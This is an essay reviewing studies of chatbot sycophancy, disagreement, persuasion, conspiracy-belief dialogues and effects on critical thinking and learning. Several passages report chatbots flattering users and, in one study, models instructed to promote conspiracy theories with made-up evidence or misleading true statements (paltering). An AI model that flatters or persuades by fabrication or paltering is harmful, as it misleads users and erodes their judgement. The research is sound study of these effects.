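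*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme, by 2.68 percentage points, and more certain, by 4.04. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. This casts doubt on the idea that ordinary chatbots are always sycophantic, and suggests that how much they agree depends on the subject as well as the model.

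Accounts of the disagreeable chatbot's effects conflict. According to the preprint's abstract, the chatbot reduced both extremity and certainty, and Iyer quotes a fall in extremity of 2.28 points compared with the control group. But Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports that it lowered neither compared with the control group. The two accounts cannot both be true of the same comparison, so the fall may have appeared in one experiment and not in another. Futurism also quotes a conclusion worded differently from the abstract's, and may therefore describe a different version of the preprint.

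Iyer's figure is more specific, and Futurism wrongly describes the third experiment as having the same four groups as the other two. Disagreement therefore probably had some effect in at least one experiment, but we should not assume that it did in all three. Even the favourable figure is small, a drop of 2.28 on a 100-point scale of extremity. Everyone may have softened slightly, or a few people may have softened a lot while most did not move.

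The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested what makes such conversations effective. It split both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbot into a version that supplied facts and a version that only validated or disagreed. People ended up more extreme after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Disagreement without facts therefore seems to have affected people's opinions no differently from validation without facts.

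This suggests that people respond more to the content of a challenge than to the fact that the chatbot disagrees. The number puzzle used by Batista and Griffiths also supports this. When the chatbot supplied sequences that didn't fit people's guesses about the rule, their confidence fell by about 20 points, even though nobody told them they were wrong. People have less invested in a rule about even numbers than in their politics, so we would expect a larger drop in the puzzle. But the contrasts Iyer reports from the third experiment compare agreement with disagreement, so they don't show whether supportive facts hardened people's opinions or opposing facts softened them.

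### Preparing for an argument with a person

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) did use a balanced chatbot in a smaller experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They had 83 people discuss a social issue with a chatbot before discussing it by text with another person. The chatbot consistently opposed some people's views, consistently reinforced those of others, and gave the rest both sides without endorsing either.

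People who had faced opposition were more likely than those in either of the other groups to change their initial opinions in the later discussion. This is the most direct support for the third premise, because opposition did better than a balanced presentation as well as flattery. The people who had faced opposition also trusted the chatbot less. Users can apparently distrust a chatbot and still be persuaded by what it said, perhaps because they can judge an argument, unlike a bare verdict, without relying on its source.

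But the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, and the change appeared only after a second conversation. The opposing chatbot may have persuaded people itself, or made them more willing to give way to the next person who disagreed with them. Song and colleagues interpret the result as greater openness to revising one's opinion. But a person tired of arguing would also change her answer, and counting changed opinions doesn't distinguish openness from fatigue.

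Reinforcement from the chatbot also led people to use more agreeable language in the later conversations with their human partners. If they picked up this habit from the chatbot, a flattering chatbot might make people more pleasant to talk to without making them reconsider.

### Confidence after agreement and disagreement

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with a chatbot that had one of four personas: ordinary baseline, objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They rated their confidence before and after the discussion, and across the study it rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The average change did not differ significantly between personas. Part of the rise may therefore come simply from talking a task through.

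However, the odds that a person lost confidence were about five times higher with the objective persona than with the baseline. The two results are compatible. If 5 of 100 baseline users lost a point and 40 gained one, while 20 of 100 users of the objective persona lost a point and 55 gained one, the average rise would be 0.35 in both groups, even though four times as many people in the second group became less confident. An objective chatbot might well produce this pattern by raising the confidence of people who had a task right and lowering it for those who had it wrong.

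The evidence for the fivefold difference is weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14, and the overall test for differences in lost confidence narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056). People had about as many exchanges with the objective persona (3.57 on average) as with the other three, including the strongly sycophantic one (3.28).

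Someone who becomes more confident whenever a chatbot agrees with her, but ignores it whenever it disagrees, is violating the rules of probability.

Let *p* be the woman's confidence in a belief before she asks the chatbot. Let *p*ₐ be her confidence if it agrees and *p*_d her confidence if it disagrees. If she takes its answer as evidence and updates correctly, her present confidence must equal the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

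$$p = P(\text{agree})\,p_a + P(\text{disagree})\,p_d$$

Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{agree})\,(p_a - p) = P(\text{disagree})\,(p - p_d)$$

The rise in her confidence after agreement, multiplied by how often she expects agreement, must equal the fall after disagreement, multiplied by how often she expects disagreement. If she raised her confidence whenever the independent chatbot described earlier agreed with her, but didn't lower it when the chatbot disagreed, her average confidence in her hundred beliefs would rise from 80 to 86 per cent, although only 80 of them are true.

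Most chatbot users should instead react more strongly to disagreement than to agreement. Someone who expects a chatbot to agree nine times in ten should react nine times as strongly when it disagrees. If agreement raises her confidence by 2 points, disagreement should lower it by 18. If she decides that a chatbot's answers about a moral dilemma aren't useful, she can ignore its disagreement, but she should then ignore its agreement too.

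### Why people might not reconsider

People may respond weakly to a chatbot's disagreement because they discount the source. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments in which people tended to dismiss an AI's suggestion when it contradicted them and events were otherwise going as they expected. They often assumed that the AI was malfunctioning. When something unexpected had disrupted their understanding of the situation, they stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own. If this holds for investments, the woman would be most likely to dismiss a warning while her shares are still rising, which is when it would be most useful to her.

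Users who conclude that a chatbot must be broken because it disagrees with them make the same mistake as the diner with the restaurant bill, but people do sometimes have an independent reason to doubt a chatbot. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants viewed the disagreeable chatbot as highly biased and the sycophantic one as unbiased. They were right about the disagreeable chatbot, which the researchers had told to question whatever view a participant held, and they had reason to give its objections less weight than those of an independent chatbot. Their mistake was to think that the sycophantic chatbot was any less biased. Futurism reports that people considered the sycophantic chatbot less biased even when both chatbots supplied facts.

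A second explanation is that disagreement threatens a person's self-image. If giving up an opinion feels like admitting to being stupid, people have a motive to keep it. In the same experiments, people rated themselves on traits such as intelligence, kindness and how well informed they were. The sycophantic chatbots raised these ratings and, according to Futurism, the disagreeable ones lowered them. Arguing about healthcare seems to have affected how intelligent people thought they were.

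The ratings do not show that anyone acted on this motive. Lower self-ratings could be more accurate, because people tend to consider themselves better than average and many of them must be wrong. But nobody compared the ratings with how intelligent or well informed the participants were. A chatbot that lowered everyone's opinion of themselves would correct some people and discourage those who had judged themselves accurately.

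A third explanation is reactance, which is how people respond when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, point out that advice to eat healthily can strengthen a person's wish for the original meal, because sticking to it reasserts their independence. The woman might fully accept the point about five-year records and still buy the shares because she took the advice as an order.

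These explanations call for different remedies. If a user discounts the chatbot because it objects to everything, evidence that it also agrees when people are right should help, but politeness would not. If her self-image is at stake, criticising the inference without commenting on her competence should help. If she resents pressure, the chatbot could explicitly leave the decision to her.

### Commands and suggestions

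Cox and colleagues tested whether the style of a chatbot's advice affects reactance. They asked 158 people to imagine two situations, one where the decision mainly affected them and one where it affected society. In each, participants told a chatbot about a plan that went against recommended behaviour, such as buying a bigger television or watering plants with a hosepipe, and the chatbot tried to persuade them to change it.

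The chatbot was direct with some people: "You should not buy a new larger television. You should save your money instead." It was polite with others, in one example saying that it respected the person's choice and asking whether they had considered a lighter meal. A third version used what the researchers call verbal leakage, in which the chatbot seems to let its disapproval slip, hesitates, and then makes a milder suggestion.

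The direct chatbot provoked the most resistance and changed people's intentions the least. The polite one made people less angry, felt less threatening to their freedom and was generally the most persuasive, but people found it unsurprising and sometimes boring. The chatbot with verbal leakage came between the two in persuasiveness. It provoked some reactance, but people found it funnier and more engaging. The slips are feigned, since a designer chose them to make the chatbot seem spontaneous.

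The polite messages differed from the direct ones in more than tone, so their advantage doesn't show that people reconsider only when criticism is gentle. The direct messages were commands, and the published examples of them give no reasons. Several of the polite examples mention a benefit, such as better health or a smaller carbon footprint, and some ask a question or acknowledge the person's right to choose. Any of these differences could explain the advantage. None of the three styles includes plainly worded criticism with a reason attached, such as "You noticed this company because its shares had risen, so the rise can't also test your choice".

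Cox and colleagues cite an experiment in which Carpenter and Pascual made some requests directly and then added that the other person was free to refuse. People found these requests less threatening than either plain direct requests or polite ones, and complied with them more often. If the same is true of chatbots, they could state an objection clearly, without softening it, and add that the decision belongs to the user.

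Cox and colleagues also review research that casts doubt on any general rule about tone. People exercised harder with an impolite robot because it made them feel competitive, while they sometimes found a polite one insincere. Commands about diet provoked more reactance as text than from a robot with a face and gestures, but a study of advice on saving energy and resources found that more human-like cues could increase reactance. The purpose of an argument may matter more than its tone. Song and colleagues describe an experiment by Tanprasert and colleagues in which a chatbot that argued persuasively encouraged people to reflect on their own views, while one that argued mainly to win led them to reinforce their counterarguments.

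The participants in *Polite But Boring?* were also defending plans that the researchers had given them, so they had no actual television time to give up, and they replied by pressing buttons with prepared answers. Real plans might provoke more reactance, because people care about them, or less, because people making real decisions have more use for the advice.

### When keeping one's view is reasonable

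Premise 3 would be too strong if it required people to change their opinions whenever a chatbot challenged them. Disputes over abortion and gun control are partly about values, and an American adult has probably heard the main arguments on both sides many times. If she has already taken an argument into account, hearing it again from a chatbot gives her no new evidence. A shift of two points might then be about right, or even too large.

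Moral dilemmas raise a similar difficulty. Suppose someone has to choose between keeping a promise to a friend and helping a stranger in greater need. If a chatbot points out a consequence she has missed, she should reconsider. But if it only ranks the two obligations differently, she may reasonably keep her own ranking. Researchers who classified her as stubborn would be assuming that the dilemma has a correct answer and that the chatbot gave it.

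The woman with the savings can separate her preference about risk from her belief about the shares. She may prefer a small chance of a large gain to a safe but modest return, and no fact about shares would show that this preference is wrong. But her belief that five years of gains predict a sixth is open to correction. After a good challenge, she might give up that belief and still buy the shares as a gamble she can afford. Researchers who recorded only whether she bought them would conclude that the chatbot had failed to make her reconsider.

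A better experiment would vary the quality of the objections. Researchers could give some people a strong objection to a claim and others a weak one, written in the same style and with the same confidence. People who reconsider well should change their views more after the strong objection than after the weak one. If both groups changed their views by the same amount, they would be yielding to disagreement regardless of its quality, and if neither group changed its views, they would be ignoring the disagreement. The experiment could even use a moral dilemma, if judges on both sides agreed beforehand which objections were strong.

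## Correction and persuasion: whether changed minds are closer to the truth

A strong objection can still be mistaken, so people who reconsider may change their minds for the worse. The fourth premise is that reconsidering brings users closer to the truth and strengthens their own reasoning. To test the first part, researchers need questions with known answers, and gun control debates and family quarrels seldom provide them.

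### Persuasion, correction and reasoning

Persuasion means changing a person's beliefs by communicating with her. It can work through a sound argument or a confident tone, and the new belief can be true or false. A successful correction is persuasion that leaves her closer to the truth. She reasons when she weighs the arguments herself, so that different arguments would have led her to a different conclusion.

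Suppose the woman with the savings was 80 per cent sure that five years of gains predict a sixth, and is 40 per cent sure after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot has persuaded her and also corrected her, because the belief is false. But the drop alone doesn't show whether she reasoned. If she was merely impressed by a long, confident reply, a similar reply in favour of the shares might have made her 95 per cent sure.

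### Conversations with believers in conspiracy theories

The best evidence that chatbots can correct people comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each description in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. For 60 per cent of participants, the model then tried to talk them out of the belief over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers had given it each person's stated evidence, so it could respond to that evidence directly. The other participants talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats.

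Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people whose theory the model had challenged than in the control group, and by 12.3 points more when the researchers repeated the experiment. That is about a fifth of the original belief. In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of the challenged group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. Belief did not rebound significantly after ten days or after two months. The effect was smaller among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but their belief still fell by about 6 points.

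These changes were mostly corrections, since the theories were mostly false. The chatbot's arguments also seem to have been accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of conversations as true and one as misleading. About 1 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments, and their belief did not fall significantly. This is encouraging, but there were so few of them that the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

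*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to a problem while the journal investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the paper and its analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a coding error added extraneous rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected files, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. They still report a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent that lasts two months, but the detailed figures above come from the original version. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two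 of their own experiments.

### Whether the facts or the manner did the work

The chatbot seems to have changed people's minds through the evidence it presented, rather than by being polite, patient or a machine. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversation in eight ways, and the effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. The effect survived when the researchers told people that the AI meant to change their minds, when they asked people to debate the AI, and when the model offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect also does not seem to depend on a computer's authority, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found it even when participants thought the AI was human.

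Rabb, Levontin and colleagues compared arguments with bare assertion in *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, a study of 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. One control group heard only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any arguments against it. Compared with that message, a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the belief reduced it substantially. Together with the experiments on gun control, where disagreement seemed to matter only when the chatbot supplied facts, this is fairly good evidence that people respond to the facts and arguments a chatbot gives them and not just to its verdict.

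Yet a conversation can reduce belief in a conspiracy theory more than a list of facts does. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied theories about two events within days of each: the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some believers talked to a version of Google's Gemini that argued against their theory, and others read 15 fact-checked points about the event. Belief fell by 5.6 points more after the conversation than after the list for the Trump theories, and by 6.5 points more for the Kirk theories. The conversation may have worked better because Gemini replied to each person's own reasons. But it also took about seven minutes and required people to write, so effort could explain some of the difference.

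Little was known about Trump's attacker when the first of these experiments took place, so the model had few facts to offer. It urged caution while information was limited, asked open questions and recommended credible sources more often than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. Belief still fell by about 7 points relative to an unrelated conversation, much as it did in the Kirk experiment, where more facts were available. Pointing out that a theory lacks evidence can apparently work as well as supplying evidence against it, though the researchers did not assign these strategies at random.

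Recent news also makes it harder to tell whether a chatbot has corrected anyone. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered. Anyone who deferred to it would have replaced one false belief with another.

### The same conversation in reverse

A chatbot that can talk people out of false beliefs may be just as good at talking people into them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

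| Model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
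| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In every row except the third, the researchers had told the models that they could make up evidence. Both unrestricted versions of GPT-4o raised belief about as much as they lowered it. People couldn't tell from the conversation that anything was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 to 3.84 on a five-point scale), and thought the chatbot that promoted a theory was more collaborative and no more biased. This is understandable, because they already half believed the theory and the other chatbot was telling them they were wrong.

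Truth did have some advantages. With the first model, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. After they heard the case for it, the proportion rose by at most 9 points with any model, and the rise was never significant. People seem to have higher standards for what they say in public than for what they privately think.

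The false beliefs were also easy to undo. After the first model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than it had started. One participant in a later experiment began 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99 per cent after hearing the case for it, and finished at 10 per cent. A person who moves 50 points one way and 89 points back within a single session seems to be following whichever chatbot spoke last, although learning that the first chatbot had misled them was an excellent reason to discard its claims.

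Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its power to promote the theories by roughly two-thirds. In about 15 per cent of these conversations it did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, although few of its claims were false. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. If a chatbot correctly told the woman with the savings that the company's sales had doubled and that two analysts recommended the shares, but left out the company's debts, she could check every claim and still reach the wrong conclusion.

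When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Whether a chatbot misleads people on request therefore depends a good deal on how its developer trained it.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) attributes much of chatbots' political persuasiveness to the amount of information they include in a reply. It also reports that the training and instructions that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. One plausible reason is that a model trained or instructed to supply more facts will start inventing them when it runs out of true ones.

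The conspiracy experiments suggest that this trade-off is much worse for a chatbot that argues for something false. Restricting GPT-4o to accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but not significantly less effective at arguing against them. Making more false claims did not reliably make a model more persuasive either. Gemini had the highest share of false claims of any model in the table, yet it promoted conspiracy theories less effectively than Claude or Grok. So a developer does not have to sacrifice accuracy to build a chatbot that corrects people, but rewarding a chatbot for changing minds on any subject may lead it to make things up.

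Hackenburg and colleagues later compared chatbots with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) and found the chatbots more persuasive. An ordinary user who loses an argument to a chatbot therefore learns rather little about who was right, because the chatbot might also have won if it had argued the other side.

We can estimate how much people gain from such a persuasive partner. Let *r* be the share of disagreements in which the chatbot argues for the true side. Let *d*ₜ be the number of points by which it moves people when it is right, and *d*_f the number when it is wrong. The average movement towards the truth is then

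$$G = r\,d_t - (1-r)\,d_f$$

The table applies this to GPT-4o, treating arguments against a conspiracy theory as right and arguments for one as wrong.

| How often the chatbot is right | Standard GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 70% | 5.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 90% | 10.4 points | 9.4 points |

If the standard model were right only half the time, its persuasion would leave people about as far from the truth as before. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate helps most when it is often on the wrong side, and makes little difference when it is nearly always right. These figures are rough because they come from people who had no firm opinion, and a chatbot that is honestly mistaken may argue differently from one told to promote a conspiracy. But they show that the first half of the fourth premise depends on the second premise,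 because reconsidering brings users closer to the truth on average only if the chatbot mostly objects to false claims.

### Yielding to a chatbot that is right

Suppose the chatbot is right about the shares, and the woman drops her belief because the chatbot sounded knowledgeable. She now has a true belief, which may save her a lot of money. But her judgement hasn't improved. Like the user who accepted all ten of a chatbot's answers and got eight right, she would have accepted a false claim from the same chatbot just as readily.

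*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this worry. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their accompanying pictures were real or fake. They first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with GPT-4o and judged them again, and finally judged new items without help. The researchers had already discarded the items that GPT-4o got wrong, so anyone who simply accepted its view would have had a perfect score on the items they discussed.

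Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points during the discussions, and people who started out wrong changed their answer in 81 per cent of the conversations. The improvement did not carry over to new items. Participants' unaided accuracy right after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, did not change significantly.

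Rani and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have damaged people's ability to detect misinformation. That is possible, but the study had no comparison group that did the same sessions without a chatbot, and the researchers mention fatigue as a possible explanation. The evidence better supports the conclusion that people got the right answers from the chatbot without learning how to find them. Judging pictures is also an unusual skill, and an argument about a share or a conspiracy theory may have a more lasting effect than a remark about odd shadows in one photograph.

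Defenders of correction can reply that this sets the standard too high. People learn most of what they know from others, and a person's epistemic position includes her evidence as well as her skill in reasoning. If the chatbot tells the woman that many companies with five good years went on to fail, and names some, she has new evidence. She can look the companies up, repeat the point to her brother, and find out whether he has an answer to it. She could do none of this if the chatbot had only said no. The experiments in which persuasion failed without counterevidence suggest that many people responded to reasons of this sort.

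Costello, Pennycook and Rand argue that people must have seriously considered the arguments, because the change lasted two months and belief in other conspiracy theories also fell a little. The first point is weak, since beliefs that people accept on someone's word can last just as long. Most of us have believed for decades that the sun is about 150 million kilometres away without ever seeing the reasoning. The later experiments weaken the second point, because promoting one conspiracy theory raised belief in others. If a fall in other conspiracy beliefs shows that people reasoned well, it is hard to explain why the same kind of conversation can also raise them.

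The reply therefore works only for evidence that the user can check and that gives a fair picture. People can seldom check facts in the middle of a conversation, and checking would not expose paltering or true examples that a sycophantic chatbot has chosen to fit their guess. To protect herself, the woman would have to ask what the chatbot had left out, which takes some of the judgement that, according to the objection, she lacks.

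### Telling yielding from understanding

Researchers could find out how much a person understood by testing her later, without the original conversation in front of her. They could ask her to restate the reason, give her a new case where it applies, and have the same chatbot offer her a bad argument.

| Test | If she yielded | If she understood |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why five years of gains don't predict a sixth | "The chatbot said it was risky" | Mentions companies that had the same record and then failed |
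| A friend recommends another share that has risen for five years | Takes the tip | Asks how many similar shares have since fallen |
| The same chatbot recommends a fund only because it has had five good years | Accepts, because the chatbot was right last time | Objects that this is the mistake it warned her about |

Restating a reason is the easiest of these tests, and someone could pass it by repeating words she does not understand. Passing would still show that she remembers some of the evidence, not just the conclusion. The test would also be easy to add to experiments in which participants now give only a number from 0 to 100.

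A few researchers have looked for transfer to new cases, with mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to kill him. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that the odds of thinking the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden from most people were about half as high among participants who had argued with the chatbot about the first. But a preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment asked about a shooting and arson attack at a Michigan church, and the earlier conversation made no significant difference to those answers. General belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for who had returned for the follow-up.

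Even if people clearly came to believe fewer conspiracy theories, the result would be hard to interpret, because they might just have become less willing to believe any of them, including the true ones. A good test would include both real and imaginary conspiracies and check whether people had become better at telling them apart.

The bad argument from the same chatbot is the most informative test, because people who understood the correction should reject the argument, while people who merely deferred to the chatbot should accept it. None of these experiments ran the test in this form. The researchers who had a chatbot promote conspiracy theories came close, but their participants had not first learned from the same chatbot how to spot the flaw. An experiment could teach people one principle through a sound correction, then have the chatbot violate that principle in some later replies and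 respect it in others. The sound replies are needed to distinguish people who understood the principle from people who had stopped listening to the chatbot, since both groups would reject the bad arguments.

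## Critical thinking: questions, delay and what remains without the chatbot

The second half of the fourth premise is that a chatbot strengthens the user's reasoning. Researchers can also test this more crudely, by taking the chatbot away and giving the user a new problem.

If the woman with the savings avoids a bad investment while a chatbot is questioning her, her performance has improved. Her skill has improved only if she also does better later, when a friend recommends a share and she has nothing to consult. We would also need to compare her with someone who practised as much without the chatbot, because people get better at most tasks by repeating them and worse when they are tired. Rani and colleagues' study of headlines had no such comparison.

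More effort also doesn't always produce better thinking. The woman could spend an hour worrying about an objection and end up with a worse plan, or she could see the flaw in ten seconds. Questionnaires, time logs and message counts mostly measure effort, so somebody has to assess her answer to measure its quality.

### Whether ordinary chatbots weaken thinking

Much of the worry about AI and critical thinking rests on people's reports of their own effort. In the Microsoft Research survey mentioned earlier, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), knowledge workers with more confidence in themselves reported more critical thinking, while those with more confidence in AI reported less. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) notes that the workers also described a shift from gathering information to checking it, and from carrying out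 tasks to overseeing them. Thinking less about a task may be a loss, but people may also do so because the task is easy and the AI does it well. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these possibilities.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, measured the quality of people's work instead. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and was offering $19 million if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending a decision. They earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for assessing how far to trust them, and lost points for inventing or repeating things.

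Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. Within each group, people could ask a GPT-4o chatbot about the documents during the first third of the time, throughout, during the last third, or not at all.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall of the documents, 30 minutes (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
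| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it late, though not significantly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The study shows that the effect of the timing of access depended on how much time people had. Zhi and colleagues also conclude that early access impaired the work of people who had enough time, but none of the differences between the 30-minute essay scores was significant on its own.

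The evidence about memory is firmer. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less of the documents than those who worked alone. They were also worse at judging which documents to trust, getting 34 per cent right compared with 44 per cent. This would matter if the woman with the savings later had to defend her decision without the chatbot, because she would remember less of the evidence for it.

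Among people given 30 minutes, those with late access to the chatbot made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them had given only arguments against the company's offer, and added about two in its favour once the chatbot was available. One participant read the documents, reached a decision and wrote the essay before asking the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer. The chatbot listed points for and against. Nobody had told it to challenge users, but its opposing points could challenge the position the participant had already formed.

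The groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, even though their essays and memories differed. This is a reason to be cautious about any design supported only by users' feeling that they had thought harder.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary chatbots do little harm, at least on familiar questions. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) had 194 people use either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini to research one of four old debates, such as whether to ban bottled water or require school uniforms. Afterwards, chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 arguments they had not given before, compared with 2.58 for search users. The two groups also explained their opinions about equally well, scoring 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4 for critical reasoning. Chatbot users spent about eight minutes on their research, and search users spent about five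 and a half.

The study was large enough to detect a moderate difference but could easily have missed a small one, and the reasoning score came from explanations of two to five sentences. Most people have also already heard the arguments for and against school uniforms. Yu and colleagues mention much larger studies by Melumad and Yun, with more than 10,000 participants in total, in which people learned less deeply from language-model summaries than from web searches. So it is unclear how much harm a challenging chatbot would need to undo, and the answer probably depends on whether the chatbot replaces reading that people needed to do.

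### Better practice and worse exams

A school experiment shows most clearly how performance with a chatbot can differ from skill without it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students mathematics problems to practise on. One group used a plain tutor that worked like ChatGPT and would solve a problem when asked. Another used a guarded tutor, which was instructed to give hints instead of the answer. A third group practised without AI. Both tutors used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current models.

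During practice, students with the plain tutor got grades 48 per cent higher than students without AI, and those with the guarded tutor got grades 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the plain tutor scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the guarded tutor scored about the same as that group.

Judged by practice grades alone, both tutors looked worth recommending. But the plain tutor seems to have let students skip the work they would have learned from. The guarded tutor prevented most of that harm, but although it raised practice grades hugely, it gave students no clear advantage in the exam. This supports a weaker claim than the fourth premise, namely that making students work for an answer is better for their skill than giving it to them. It has not been shown to be better than ordinary practice.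 The guarded tutor also had the solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, so the tutors differed in more than whether they withheld answers.

A chatbot can also teach by example, without challenging the user. Su and colleagues cite writing experiments with differing results. Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved people's essays but not their knowledge or their ability to apply it elsewhere. Lira and colleagues found that practising with AI could improve people's later unaided writing when the AI gave them useful examples to learn from. The woman with the savings might learn as much from a well-reasoned analysis of a different company as from criticism of her own plan, provided that she studied the analysis and did not just copy its conclusion.

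### Thinking first

Several designs make people do some thinking before the chatbot helps. Like a good question, withholding help requires the user to produce a reason of her own, though it isn't a challenge in the sense used so far because the chatbot hasn't objected to anything. Cognitive forcing functions apply the same idea to decisions, for example by making people reason about a problem before they see an AI's advice.

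Su and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a version for writing called Engage-to-Unlock. They asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. People in the Engage-to-Unlock group could talk to Gemini from the start, but only in a mode designed for guided learning. A second mode, which would write text for them, became available once another model had checked that their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it.

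One comparison group could have Gemini write text immediately, and another had no AI. The fourth group also had to wait for the writing mode, but it arrived on a schedule copied from someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what the person had written. This was meant to separate the effect of thinking first from the effect of waiting. In nearly two-thirds of the cases where the writing mode arrived, the person had not yet written both a position and an argument.

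Without AI, everyone then judged eight short passages about the same four sources. Half the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support.

| Average or share | Writing help at once | After engaging | After a copied delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the chatbot | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay taken word for word from the chatbot | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
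| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages spotted and correctly diagnosed | 38% | 44% | 45% |

People who had to engage first asked the chatbot more, copied less and reported more effort than people who got writing help at once. They later judged the passages almost five minutes faster, but were not significantly better at finding and diagnosing the flaws. All four groups told sound passages from flawed ones about equally well, in 62 to 66 per cent of cases. When people who had to engage first spotted a flaw, they correctly identified its type 90 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for people who got immediate help. This comparison leaves out the flaws each group missed, so it doesn't show that they were better at diagnosis overall.

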